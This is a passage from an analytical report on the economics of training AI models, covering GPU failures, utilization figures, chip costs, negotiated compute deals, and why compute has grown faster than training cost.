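Failures matter more as clusters grow. BLOOM's cluster had one or two GPU failures a week, which barely slowed training because spare servers took over and the software saved the model every three hours. At the same failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 6,144 GPUs would have 16 to 32 failures a week. The AI company Reflection used 6,144 GB300s to pre-train Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the run had to recover 103 times in about 20 days, or roughly once every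 five hours.

Training typically resumed within 10 minutes, but then took another 50 to reach 95% of full speed. Goodput for the whole run was 77%, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. After Reflection adjusted how often it saved the model and improved its detection of faulty hardware, goodput rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

### Utilization by model

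GPT-3's training had low hardware utilization. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) reports that it took 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s, each running at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, or about 20% of peak.

Gopher's training on 300 billion tokens in 920 hours works out to a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 30%, or 38% if recomputation is counted. The speeds given for Megatron-Turing NLG also seem to include recomputation. A step of 1,920 sequences with 2,048 tokens each took 60.1 seconds on 2,240 GPUs, which is only 93 trillion model FLOP/s per GPU. The table gives MFU throughout.

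| Model | Published | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100s | 20% |
| Gopher | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3s | 30% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 2,240 to 3,360 A100s | 30% to 27% |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 384 A100s | about 36% while running, 32% overall |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | A100s | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 41% |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21% at full speed, 18% with restarts |

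The Llama 2 figure comes from the model's chip-hours and training data. Patel and Nishball cite the Llama 3 figure from Meta's paper, along with 38% for a later stage that trained the model to process longer texts.

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports higher figures for the A100, from 44% of peak for a model with 1.7 billion weights to 52% for one with a trillion. However, BLOOM's planners treated the paper's speeds as hardware FLOP/s, which include recomputed operations. Excluding those operations would lower the range to roughly 33% to 39%.

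The TPU v3 and the V100 have almost the same peak performance, 123 and 125 trillion FLOP/s. But four Google models that Patterson and colleagues measured ran at 34 to 48 trillion FLOP/s per TPU, compared with 24.6 trillion per V100 for GPT-3. Google had therefore reached 28–39% utilization by 2019 and 2020, so GPT-3 is a poor baseline for the industry as a whole.

The growth rate of utilization depends heavily on the baseline model. Utilization doubled in the four years from GPT-3 to Llama 3, or 1.2x a year. It grew only about 1.1x a year if the baseline is Gopher, which DeepMind trained at the end of 2020.

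Epoch AI found that hardware utilization in frontier model training grew 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. At that rate, utilization would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute, with an interval of 0% to 12%. Epoch AI left utilization out of its main breakdown because the effect was small and only 22 models had utilization estimates. The interval includes no growth, so the trend is weak evidence that utilization has risen steadily.

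### What software alone can do

Patel and Nishball's 2025 benchmarks isolate the effect of software by comparing successive versions of Nvidia's training software on the same task and hardware, a GPT-3-sized model trained on 128 H100s. The FLOP/s figures below are utilization multiplied by the H100's peak, which is 990 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in FP8.

| | January 2024 | December 2024 | Gain |
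|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 utilization | 34% | 54% | 1.6x |
| BF16 speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 337 | 535 | 1.6x |
| FP8 utilization | 29.5% | 39.5% | 1.3x |
| FP8 speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 584 | 782 | 1.3x |
| FP8 speed relative to BF16 | 1.7x | 1.5x | |

Nvidia's engineers raised utilization by fusing more operations and writing communication code that takes up less of the chip. At a fixed $1.42 per GPU-hour, the FP8 improvement cut the cost of training GPT-3 on its original 300 billion tokens from $218,000 to $162,000. In BF16, a year of software work raised FLOP per dollar almost as much as all causes combined do in a typical year.

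FP8 doubles the peak but gave only about 1.5 times the BF16 throughput in December:

2 × 39.5 ÷ 54 = 1.46

Energy use was 3.63 joules per token in BF16, 1.48 times as much as the 2.46 joules in FP8. When arithmetic gets faster, memory and communication take up a larger share of the time, so utilization falls.

Precision and utilization must therefore be counted together. Suppose a developer used BF16 in January and FP8 in December. Multiplying the doubled peak by the 1.6x software gain in BF16 suggests that training got 3.2 times faster. The chips actually went from 337 to 782 trillion FLOP/s, a gain of 2.3x. The correct calculation compares January's BF16 utilization with December's FP8 utilization:

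2 × 39.5 ÷ 34 = 2.3

These are short tests on Nvidia's own cluster, so they show what good software can achieve but don't account for the failures that happen during a long run. Utilization also varies between clouds. Patel and Nishball found that one older type of H100 server at Google Cloud had 10% lower utilization than average for a dense model of 70 billion weights.

### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

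Beam's utilization is half that of Llama 3, likely in part because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. It uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token, and MFU counts only those. But the chips still have to hold all the experts and send each token to the ones that process it, so they do less arithmetic for each byte they move. On the slower Google Cloud servers, utilization for a small mixture-of-experts model was 15–20% below average, a bigger shortfall than for the dense model.

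Each GB300 in the Beam run delivered 473 trillion FLOP/s, or 21% of its BF16 peak of 2,250 trillion. Each H100 in the Llama 3 run delivered 406 trillion, or 41% of a much lower peak. SemiAnalysis puts 2026 ownership costs at $2.36 an hour for a GB300 and $1.17 for an H100. At those rates, Beam got about 40% less compute per dollar than Llama 3 would have. The runs differed in both chip and kind of model, and Beam was Reflection's first open-weight release, so the comparison doesn't show what the GB300 can do with mature software.

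Utilization over the whole run was even lower. Multiplying the 18% average by the 77% goodput gives about 14% of peak, and a direct calculation from Beam's active weights, token count and 21.9-day run gives 13%.

A developer can still save money at lower utilization if its model needs less computation. Patterson and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models can need less than a tenth of the computation of dense ones without losing accuracy. That saving is algorithmic progress, though, and lower utilization still reduces FLOP per dollar.

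Utilization falls further on longer sequences. When Reflection continued training Beam on sequences of 32,000 tokens, MFU was 13.7%, and at 512,000 tokens it was 7.7%. These figures understate the useful work because Reflection doesn't count attention, which was only about 2% of the total in pre-training but takes a larger share as sequence length grows.

Utilization is hardest to measure in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts at a task and then trains on the results. *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that verl, a software package for this kind of training, reports MFU only for the step that updates the weights. That figure excludes generation, which can occupy most of the hardware. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for Beam's main reinforcement learning stage, and roughly four to five times as many of them generated attempts as updated the model. Generating text with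 a large mixture-of-experts model leaves most of a chip's computing power idle because memory limits the speed.

Reflection did not publish a model FLOP utilization (MFU) figure for the reinforcement learning stage. An average over all the chips would probably be well below the 21% for pre-training, so utilization across a whole training run may fall as reinforcement learning takes up more of it.

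### Why utilization can't keep rising

Tests of bare matrix multiplication suggest a practical utilization limit of 80–90%, so a developer at 54% could gain at most another factor of 1.5 to 1.7. If utilization grew 1.1x a year, going from Llama 3's 41% to 82% would take a little over seven years, and every chip would then have to run as fast as it does when it only multiplies matrices.

Larger clusters tend to lower utilization. When Patel and Nishball trained a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 2,048 H100s instead of 64, FP8 utilization fell from 38.1% to 35.5%, while BF16 utilization fell by less than a point. For the 405-billion-weight version, BF16 utilization stayed around 54% from 576 to 2,304 GPUs. Meta's own run reached only 41% on 16,000 GPUs, though some of that difference probably comes from older software and the interruptions of a real run rather than cluster size.

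New chips also tend to lower utilization at first, because peak performance grows faster than memory bandwidth and engineers need time to rewrite their code for each design. A year after the H100 entered mass use, Nvidia's software reached only 34% utilization in BF16, less than Llama 2 had achieved on the older A100. Reaching 54% took another year. By then the easy improvements may already have been made, since training speed for the smallest Llama 3 model rose only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

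Training on a newer chip can still leave a lot of inefficiency to fix. In Beam, a routine that rescales numbers between layers used so much of each GPU that communication had to wait. Replacing it cut the time per step by 10%.

Some of a new chip's extra peak performance is available at once, and the rest only as software improves. Much of each software gain recovers utilization that the new chip had lowered. Even raising utilization from GPT-3's 20% to 82% would multiply FLOP per dollar by only about four, and it could happen only once.

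## In-house chips and negotiated prices

Developers using similar chips at the same utilization can get very different amounts of compute per dollar. Google trains on chips it designs itself, while OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate prices with cloud companies that have invested in them. Posted cloud prices can therefore be a poor guide to the cost of a frontier training run.

### Ways to avoid the market price

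A developer that designs its own chip avoids Nvidia's margin, which is about 80% on a B200. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture and buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. A chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce therefore costs Google:

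$1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = $2,500

At Nvidia's margin, the same chip would cost $5,000. Amazon probably pays even closer to production cost for its Trainium chips, because it owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs and its outside partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs.

A developer can also buy chips instead of renting them, which avoids the cloud company's margin. But the developer then takes on the risk that the chips will sit idle or lose value faster than expected.

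Developers that rent GPUs can get better terms by signing long contracts. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most GPUs are rented under private contracts of six months or more. AI companies dominate the four- and five-year deals, which often cover 50 to 100 megawatts of capacity, or about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. The provider can borrow cheaply against the guaranteed income, which gives it a reason to accept a lower price. Sometimes a large cloud company signs the contract and resells the capacity to the AI company, taking a share of the revenue in return for its guarantee.

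A long contract also fixes the price while market prices change. A one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By March, a customer who had signed in October was paying 28% less than a new customer.

A cloud company or chipmaker may offer a preferred customer lower rates, credits, loans or shares. These are the hardest discounts to measure, because part of the payment is not in cash.

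### When a discount affects growth

A discount lowers the cost of a training run, but a constant discount doesn't change how fast costs grow. If two runs would cost $10 million and $24 million at market prices, a developer with a 50% discount pays $5 million and $12 million. Cost grows 2.4x either way. For the discount to slow the growth of cost, it has to get larger:

Growth in cost paid = growth in cost at market prices × (1 − new discount) ÷ (1 − old discount)

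Across a sample of models, discounts likewise slow the average growth of cost if they deepen or apply to a larger share of the models. The table shows hypothetical cases over eight years, the length of the main cost series. The last column is the factor by which discounts multiply the annual growth in FLOP per dollar.

| Case | First year | Last year | Effect on the gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|
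| Constant discount | 50% | 50% | None |
| New discount | 0% | 50% | 1.09x |
| Modest discount that deepens | 20% | 40% | 1.04x |
| Large discount that deepens | 50% | 75% | 1.09x |
| Half of developers start getting 50% off | No models | Half of models | 1.04x |

The last row uses a geometric average, to match growth rates fitted on a logarithmic scale. Halving the price for half of the models lowers that average by a factor of 1.4, which is equivalent to a factor of 1.04 a year over eight years.

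Cottier and colleagues estimate that renting chips costs about twice as much as owning them, but the growth rates of the two costs aren't significantly different. A developer that switched from renting chips to buying its own could therefore make a one-time saving of about half.

### What a TPU costs Google

Google's TPUs had no sale price during the years the cost data cover, so Cottier and colleagues made a low and a high price estimate for each version and combined them.

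The low estimate starts from the cost of manufacturing an H100 system, which they put at $8,665 per GPU. They scaled this by the TPU's performance relative to the H100, then adjusted for the release date, because older hardware cost more for the same performance. For the TPU v4, which has 28% of the H100's peak performance, the calculation is:

$8,665 × 0.28 × 1.48 = about $3,600

Dividing by about 1.64 to remove the cost of the rest of the server gives roughly $2,200 for the chip. This estimate is probably too low because it omits research and development, Broadcom's involvement and the higher unit cost of making fewer chips.

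The high estimate is the price of a GPU with the same performance, based on the prices of Nvidia GPUs from around the same time. For the TPU v4 it comes to $12,119. This is probably too high because it includes Nvidia's markup. Cottier and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product:

√($2,203 × $12,119) = about $5,200

| TPU | Release | Manufacturing cost | Price of equivalent GPU | Estimate used | Discount from GPU price |
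|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2015 | $2,650 | $11,263 | $5,463 | 51% |
| v2 | 2017 | $2,619 | $9,752 | $5,054 | 48% |
| v3 | 2018 | $2,591 | $10,742 | $5,276 | 51% |
| v4 | 2021 | $2,203 | $12,119 | $5,176 | 57% |

The estimated price of every TPU version is about $5,000. Later versions are much faster, but the price of an equivalent GPU is also fairly flat, so the estimates imply a nearly constant discount of about half. The discount grows by only about 1.02x a year between v1 and v4.

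Epoch AI has since estimated the cost of several TPUs by adding up the costs of the computing dies, memory, packaging and assembly, then applying Broadcom's margin.

| TPU | Manufacturing cost | Median price to Google |
|---|---|---|
| v4 | $1,100 to $1,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | $950 to $1,400 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300 to $2,900 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600 to $1,900 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600 to $5,500 | $12,000 |

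The new estimate for the v4 is a third lower than the old one. If both it and the estimates for earlier versions are right, Google's discount from GPU prices grew from 51% in 2015 to 72% in 2021. That would be worth about 1.1x a year for models trained on TPUs, and perhaps half as much for a sample in which just under half the models used them. However, the comparison mixes two methods, and the new one doesn't cover the v1, v2 or v3.

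A flat $5,000 would clearly be wrong for later models. The v7 costs more than four times as much as the v5e because it has larger dies, more memory and a more advanced manufacturing process. Outside estimates for the v7 range from $8,000 to $13,000.

Neither set of figures includes all of Google's chip design costs. These costs are fixed, so the amount per chip falls as Google buys more chips. A hypothetical $1 billion design would add $10,000 per chip if Google bought 100,000, but only $1,000 per chip if it bought a million. Rising volume could therefore increase an in-house chip's advantage over time.

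### Cost growth without TPUs

Removing the models with estimated TPU costs raises the growth in training cost from 2.4x to 3.0x a year, according to the results table in Cottier and colleagues' paper. The paper's text gives 2.9x, but the difference is probably rounding, because the table also lists the rate as 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, which is 2.95x.

| | All models | Without TPUs |
|---|---|---|
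| Number of models | 41 | 22 |
| Growth in cost per year | 2.4x | 3.0x |
| 90% CI | 2.0x to 2.9x | 2.4x to 3.7x |
| Variation explained by the trend (R²) | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Dividing the 4.2x growth in training compute by 3.0x gives a gap of 1.4x a year, compared with 1.75x for all models. Google's cheap chips may account for the difference, but this comparison doesn't prove it.

TPU discounts are unlikely to explain the gap between the two cost trends, which diverge by a factor of 1.25 a year, or almost sixfold over eight years. To produce that gap, TPUs would have to go from none of the sample to all of it, and from no discount to an 83% discount, while the estimates assume a discount of about half. Even if every developer had paid full GPU prices at the start and trained on half-price TPUs at the end, cost growth would have fallen only from 3.0x to about 2.75x a year.

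The flat $5,000 assumption can't easily explain the result either, because it implies a nearly constant discount. Using the newer, lower estimate for the v4 would reduce the cost of the most recent TPU models. That would slow cost growth in the full sample and widen the gap between the two trends.

Most of the difference probably arises because the 22 remaining models are a different sample. The paper's cost data include AlphaZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind trained on TPUs in 2017. An expensive early model flattens a trend line by raising its start, so removing it makes the line steeper. The effect can be strong, since leaving out two similar DeepMind systems raised the compute trend from 3.3x to 4.2x a year, a factor of 1.27.

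If early TPU models flattened the cost trend because they used a lot of compute, removing them would also steepen the compute trend, and the gap between the two might hardly change. Testing this requires knowing how fast compute grew for the same 22 models, which Cottier and colleagues don't report. The 1.4x figure comes from comparing the cost of one group of models with the compute of another, so it is weak evidence that TPUs widened the gap.

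Cottier and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the cost trends (p < 0.01), so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But their test can't separate the effect of cheaper chips from the effect of a change in the kinds of models.

### TPUs and Trainium against Nvidia's chips

By late 2025, in-house chips looked far cheaper than Nvidia's. Epoch AI compared chips' peak performance per dollar, adjusted for bit width, with that of an H100 at its 2025 price:

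| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 |
| GB300 | 2.3 |
| Trainium2 | 4.4 |
| TPU v6e | 5.9 |

The Trainium2 figure is easy to check. The chip has about 66% of an H100's peak performance and costs Amazon about $4,000, while the H100 costs $26,000:

0.66 × $26,000 ÷ $4,000 = 4.3

Epoch AI warns that the comparison favors TPUs and Trainium because Nvidia's prices include its profit, while Google's and Amazon's leave out the margin they add when they rent the chips to others.

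Pricing the v6e on the same basis as the GB300, at an 80% margin, removes most of its lead. The v6e costs about $1,750 to manufacture, so it would sell for $8,750 instead of $4,100. Its score would fall from 5.9 to about 2.8, only slightly better than the GB300's 2.3. Most of the v6e's advantage therefore comes from its lower margin, and a developer gets that advantage only if it buys the chips directly from the manufacturer.

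The saving is also smaller for a whole system than for a chip. The TPU v7, also called Ironwood, has a peak of 4,614 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, compared with about 5,000 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). At $12,000 for a v7 and about $37,000 for a GB200, the TPU offers 2.8 times as much peak performance per dollar. But Google puts its total cost of ownership at only about 44% less per chip than for a GB200 server. Allowing for the slightly lower peak, that is:

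(4,614 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 0.56 = 1.6 times as much peak performance per dollar

Power, buildings and other equipment cost money regardless of who designed the chip, so an estimate based on chip prices alone would overstate how much Google saves.

### What OpenAI has paid Microsoft

Cottier and colleagues based their rental estimates on public three-year prices for models from every year. The estimates can therefore reflect changes in public prices, but they would miss any growth in private discounts.

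A lab's negotiated price for computing can be far from the public price, as in OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, and The Information, a technology news site, reported that a large part of it came as credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. As a result, Microsoft earned little from OpenAI as an Azure customer in the early years. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it may have paid for much of the model's training with credits.

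No source here gives OpenAI's hourly rate, but two reports allow a rough calculation. Willison (2024) quotes a July 2024 article that put OpenAI's inference costs at $4 billion. It said OpenAI rented the equivalent of 350,000 A100s from Microsoft and used about 290,000 of them for ChatGPT. If the $4 billion covered those chips for a year:

$4 billion ÷ (290,000 × 8,760 hours) = $1.57 per A100-hour

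*Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, from Where's Your Ed At, reports lower spending on Azure, $748 million in the second quarter of 2024. Spread over the same number of chips for 91 days, that is $1.18 per chip-hour.

The accuracy of these rates depends on the chip count, which was probably growing at the time. If OpenAI had fewer chips on average than in July, it paid more per chip than these rates imply. The count is in A100 equivalents, so a newer chip may count as several. The figures are for inference, although the same cluster might be used for training.

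On top of the hourly rate, OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of revenue. This came to $109.5 million in that quarter, which added about 15% to the inference bill. Muppidi and Holmes, in *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI’s Technology*, estimate that Microsoft's revenue from related services is more than twice its $13 billion investment. A cloud company can afford to offer cheap compute if it expects to make its money elsewhere.

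### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It rents or leases much of this hardware from companies that have invested in Anthropic or offered to finance it. Its 2026 filing for a stock market listing gives the size of these agreements.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments Anthropic owes the three largest cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the SpaceX total and the potential financing from suppliers. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) gives the total for the Broadcom leases.

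| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Potential financing from supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in leases | $42 billion |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | $20 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | $15 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | |

A chip supplier's investment in an AI developer lowers the real price of computing capacity only if the supplier overpays for the shares or charges less for the chips because it is a shareholder. If Amazon buys $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at a fair price and Anthropic spends the money on Trainium capacity, the capacity still costs $10 billion, which Anthropic has paid by giving up part of the company.

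The spending and the investment in such a deal can be hard to separate. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and Amazon immediately invested $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Up to $20 billion more depends on commercial milestones. Anthropic's spending covers Trainium chips and up to five gigawatts of capacity. By October, Amazon had invested $18 billion, and Anthropic had to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

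Broadcom's financing is a loan that makes Anthropic's chips easier to afford now but doesn't make them cheaper. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Anthropic can pay part of the rent on its chips with notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so a dollar of rent paid this way would grow to a debt of $1.56 after five years.

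Epoch AI counts roughly $35 billion in debt from other lenders to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease. Broadcom has agreed to support much of this debt, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stops paying. The guarantee probably lowers the interest rate, but standard estimates of training cost leave out interest.

Negotiated prices can also be higher than public ones. Harmon (2026), in *Anthropic Will Pay $40 Billion to Rent 220,000 GPUs From a Rival*, divides the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX by 220,000 GPUs and gets $7.78 per GPU-hour, about twice Amazon's on-demand price for an H100. The calculation is rough, because newer GPUs cost more than H100s and the fee may cover other hardware or services. Still, a developer short of computing power would plausibly pay extra to get a very large cluster at once.

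### AMD's warrants

In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) calls this warrant an inducement for OpenAI to buy AMD's chips. OpenAI receives the shares in stages, the first after the delivery of one gigawatt of MI450 GPUs and the last after purchases reach six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the final stage.

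OpenAI pays almost nothing for the shares, so unlike an ordinary investment, the warrant works as a rebate. If OpenAI met every condition and AMD's shares were worth $600:

160 million × $600 = $96 billion

The companies haven't disclosed the price of the chips, but AMD puts each gigawatt at tens of billions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware. At an illustrative $20 billion per gigawatt, the full order would cost $120 billion and the shares would offset 80% of it. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the shares would offset 32%. If AMD's share price never reached the targets, the shares could offset none of the cost.

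A cost estimate based on chip prices would miss this rebate. But the warrant can't have affected the 1.75x gap, because the cost data end almost two years before AMD issued it. Warrants could slow the growth of training costs in later years only if they became more generous or more common, and if OpenAI used the AMD chips for frontier training.

### Outside sales of TPUs

For years Google used TPUs itself or rented them out through its cloud. In 2026, Google and Broadcom began selling them directly to outside customers. Epoch AI's price-performance data doesn't yet include these sales. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027.

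TPUs make up a growing share of new computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which together have as much computing power as 2 million H100s. That was twice the computing power it shipped in the previous quarter, while new computing power worldwide doubles about every nine months.

This doesn't mean more frontier runs get Google's low costs. Anthropic pays whatever margin Google and Broadcom charge, so a run on leased TPUs may cost much more than an identical run at Google DeepMind. Also, many of the chips will serve users instead of training models.

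Outside sales complicate the estimate of Google's own costs, too. If Google can sell a TPU for $20,000 that cost it $12,000, training its own model on that chip means giving up the sale, so the chip's economic cost is closer to $20,000. The amortized method uses the $12,000 on Google's books, which makes Google's training runs look cheaper relative to those of its competitors.

### What remains undisclosed

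Anthropic's filing includes many of its contracts, but the most useful numbers are blacked out, including the price of each group of chips, the units of capacity that determine Amazon's funding and the revenue targets that determine Google's funding. The public totals can't replace them. For example, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, but calculating a price per chip-hour also requires the number of chip-hours.

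How these prices changed over time is even less clear. To tell whether a discount deepened, researchers would need the rate one developer paid in at least two years and the market price of the same chips in each of those years. The agreements described here do not provide this data for any frontier developer. Most also date from after 2023, so they provide little evidence about the discounts behind the 1.75x gap.

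## How much of the gap each factor explains

The gap of about 1.75x a year between compute growth and cost growth is a product of several smaller growth factors. The percentages behind a product don't simply add up. If performance per dollar grows 38% a year, utilization 10% and everything else 15%, the total growth is 75%, not 63%:

1.38 × 1.10 × 1.15 = 1.75

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so a factor's share of the gap is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the whole gap. For the 1.38x factor:

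ln 1.38 ÷ ln 1.75 = 0.322 ÷ 0.560 = 58%

Epoch AI has published a breakdown of compute growth, but not of the gap between compute and cost growth. The shares below are therefore rough calculations that combine its rounded growth rates with those of other sources.

### Starting from chip-hours

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each of three components of the training compute of 63 frontier models released since 2018. It repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results varied.

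| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.17x growth in compute for the same group, because different models lack data on different components. For the models with data on all three, the product grew 4.27x a year.

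The first two components give the growth in chip-hours, 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6x a year. Training cost grew 2.4x, so the cost of a chip-hour fell by about 7% a year. Adding Epoch AI's separate estimate for utilization gives this division of the gap:

| Source of the gap | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 62% |
| Higher utilization | 1.10x | 17% |
| Cheaper chip-hours | 1.08x | 14% |
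| Unexplained, from missing data | 1.04x | 7% |

By this calculation, getting more computation out of each chip-hour explains nearly four-fifths of the gap, while lower prices per chip-hour explain little of it.

Lower precision has no separate row because the 1.41x already includes it. Epoch AI used each chip's peak speed in the number format the developer used for training. If the format was unknown, it assumed 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores or similar units wherever the chip had them. It used the 32-bit speed only for chips that gained nothing from 16 bits and for models released before software for 16-bit training was.

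Much of the switch to 16 bits had already happened by 2018, when this analysis begins. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the growth in peak FLOP/s to 1.6x a year. The rule for unknown formats could also hide part of the switch. If some early models trained in 32 bits on chips that could do 16, the rule overstates their speed and understates the growth since then.

The cost of a chip-hour is the weakest part of this calculation because it depends on how fast training runs got longer. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, but Cottier and colleagues used an older figure of 1.2x.

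| Growth in training time | Growth in chip-hours | Change in cost per chip-hour | Gap from the measured factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53x | 2.6x | −7% a year | 1.7x |
| 1.4x | 2.4x | +1% a year | 1.5x |
| 1.2x | 2.0x | +18% a year | 1.3x |

Even with the 1.53x rate, chip-hours and cost are uncertain enough that the cost of a chip-hour could have fallen by as much as 30% a year or risen by more than 20%. A steady fall would be surprising for developers who bought from Nvidia, because launch prices for its data-center GPUs rose 15% a year. The average cost could still look flat partly because nearly half of the models in the cost data used TPUs, and Cottier and colleagues estimated that every TPU version cost about $5,000.

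### Starting from chip prices

The other approach starts with the growth in performance per dollar of chip price. Cottier and colleagues put this growth at 1.38x a year for 32-bit performance, which explains 58% of a 1.75x gap. Utilization growth of 1.1x explains another 17%. The remaining 25%, or 1.15x a year, must come from lower precision and cheaper access to chips combined.

The switch to 16 bits, counted as a single doubling, adds 1.09x a year, or 15% of the gap. That leaves 1.06x a year, or 10%, for in-house chips, discounts and errors in the other estimates. This remainder is plausible, since FLOP per dollar would have grown an extra 1.04x a year if half of the developers had started getting chips at half price during those years.

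But this division fits better than it should, because the 32-bit trend is a poor description of the chips used for frontier training. The A100's Tensor Cores are 16 times as fast as its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, compared with 8 times for the V100. Counting lower precision as a single doubling leaves out most of that advantage.

Utilization adds to the mismatch because developers who train in 16 bits measure it against the 16-bit peak. Multiplying it by a 32-bit price-performance trend therefore mixes baselines. A consistent calculation uses the price-performance of the training format.

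In Pilz and colleagues' data on leading AI clusters from 2019 to March 2025, performance per dollar grew 1.36x a year at 16 bits (90% CI 1.29x to 1.42x). It grew 1.51x a year (1.43x to 1.60x) when they used each cluster's highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits. The ratio between the two, 1.11x a year, is roughly what shorter number formats added to rated performance per dollar. It probably overstates the benefit for training, because the faster trend counts 8-bit speed as soon as a chip offered it, before most developers used it.

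The table compares these rates with others from earlier in the period. The last column shows how much of a 1.75x gap remains after accounting for growth in performance per dollar and 1.1x growth in utilization.

| Chips or clusters | Number format | Growth in performance per dollar | Share of the gap | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 16-bit | 1.36x | 55% | 1.17x |
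| GPUs, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 1.38x | 58% | 1.15x |
| Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 1.41x | 61% | 1.13x |
| Leading clusters, 2019–2025 | Fastest available | 1.51x | 74% | 1.05x |
| Four Nvidia GPUs, 2014–2020 | 32-bit, then 16-bit | 1.6x | 84% | 0.99x |

If the move to shorter formats counts as hardware progress, as it does in the last two rows, cheaper access explains little or none of the gap. The last row fits almost exactly, but it is based on only four chips and ends in 2020. None of these rates can show whether negotiated discounts grew. Pilz and colleagues, for example, assume a constant 15% discount wherever they have to estimate a cluster's cost.

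The ranges for individual factors are too wide to divide the gap precisely. The 90% interval for 32-bit performance per dollar is 1.26x to 1.51x, so this factor could explain 41% to 74% of a 1.75x gap. The interval for utilization, based on just 22 models, is 1.0x to 1.2x, which allows a share of 0% to 33%. Together, the two factors would leave 59% of the gap unexplained if both were at their lower ends, and would explain more than the whole gap if both were at their upper ends.

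The size of the gap is also uncertain. Pairing the low end of the compute estimate with the high end of the cost estimate gives 3.6 ÷ 2.9 = 1.2x, and the opposite pairing gives 4.9 ÷ 2.0 = 2.5x. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to 1.4x to 2.2x. The 32-bit trend alone would explain nearly all of a 1.4x gap and about 40% of a 2.2x gap.

### Compute and cost for the same models

Part of the uncertainty comes from comparing a compute trend for one set of models with a cost trend for a different set. Epoch AI publishes a table of compute and cost for 59 models, 51 of which came out by the end of 2023. Dividing each model's compute by its cost and fitting one trend to the results avoids the mismatch.

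| Models released through December 2023 | Number | Growth in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51 | 1.8x a year |
| Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 49 | 1.6x a year |
| Also without LUKE, ViT-G/14 and FLAN 137B | 46 | 1.5x a year |

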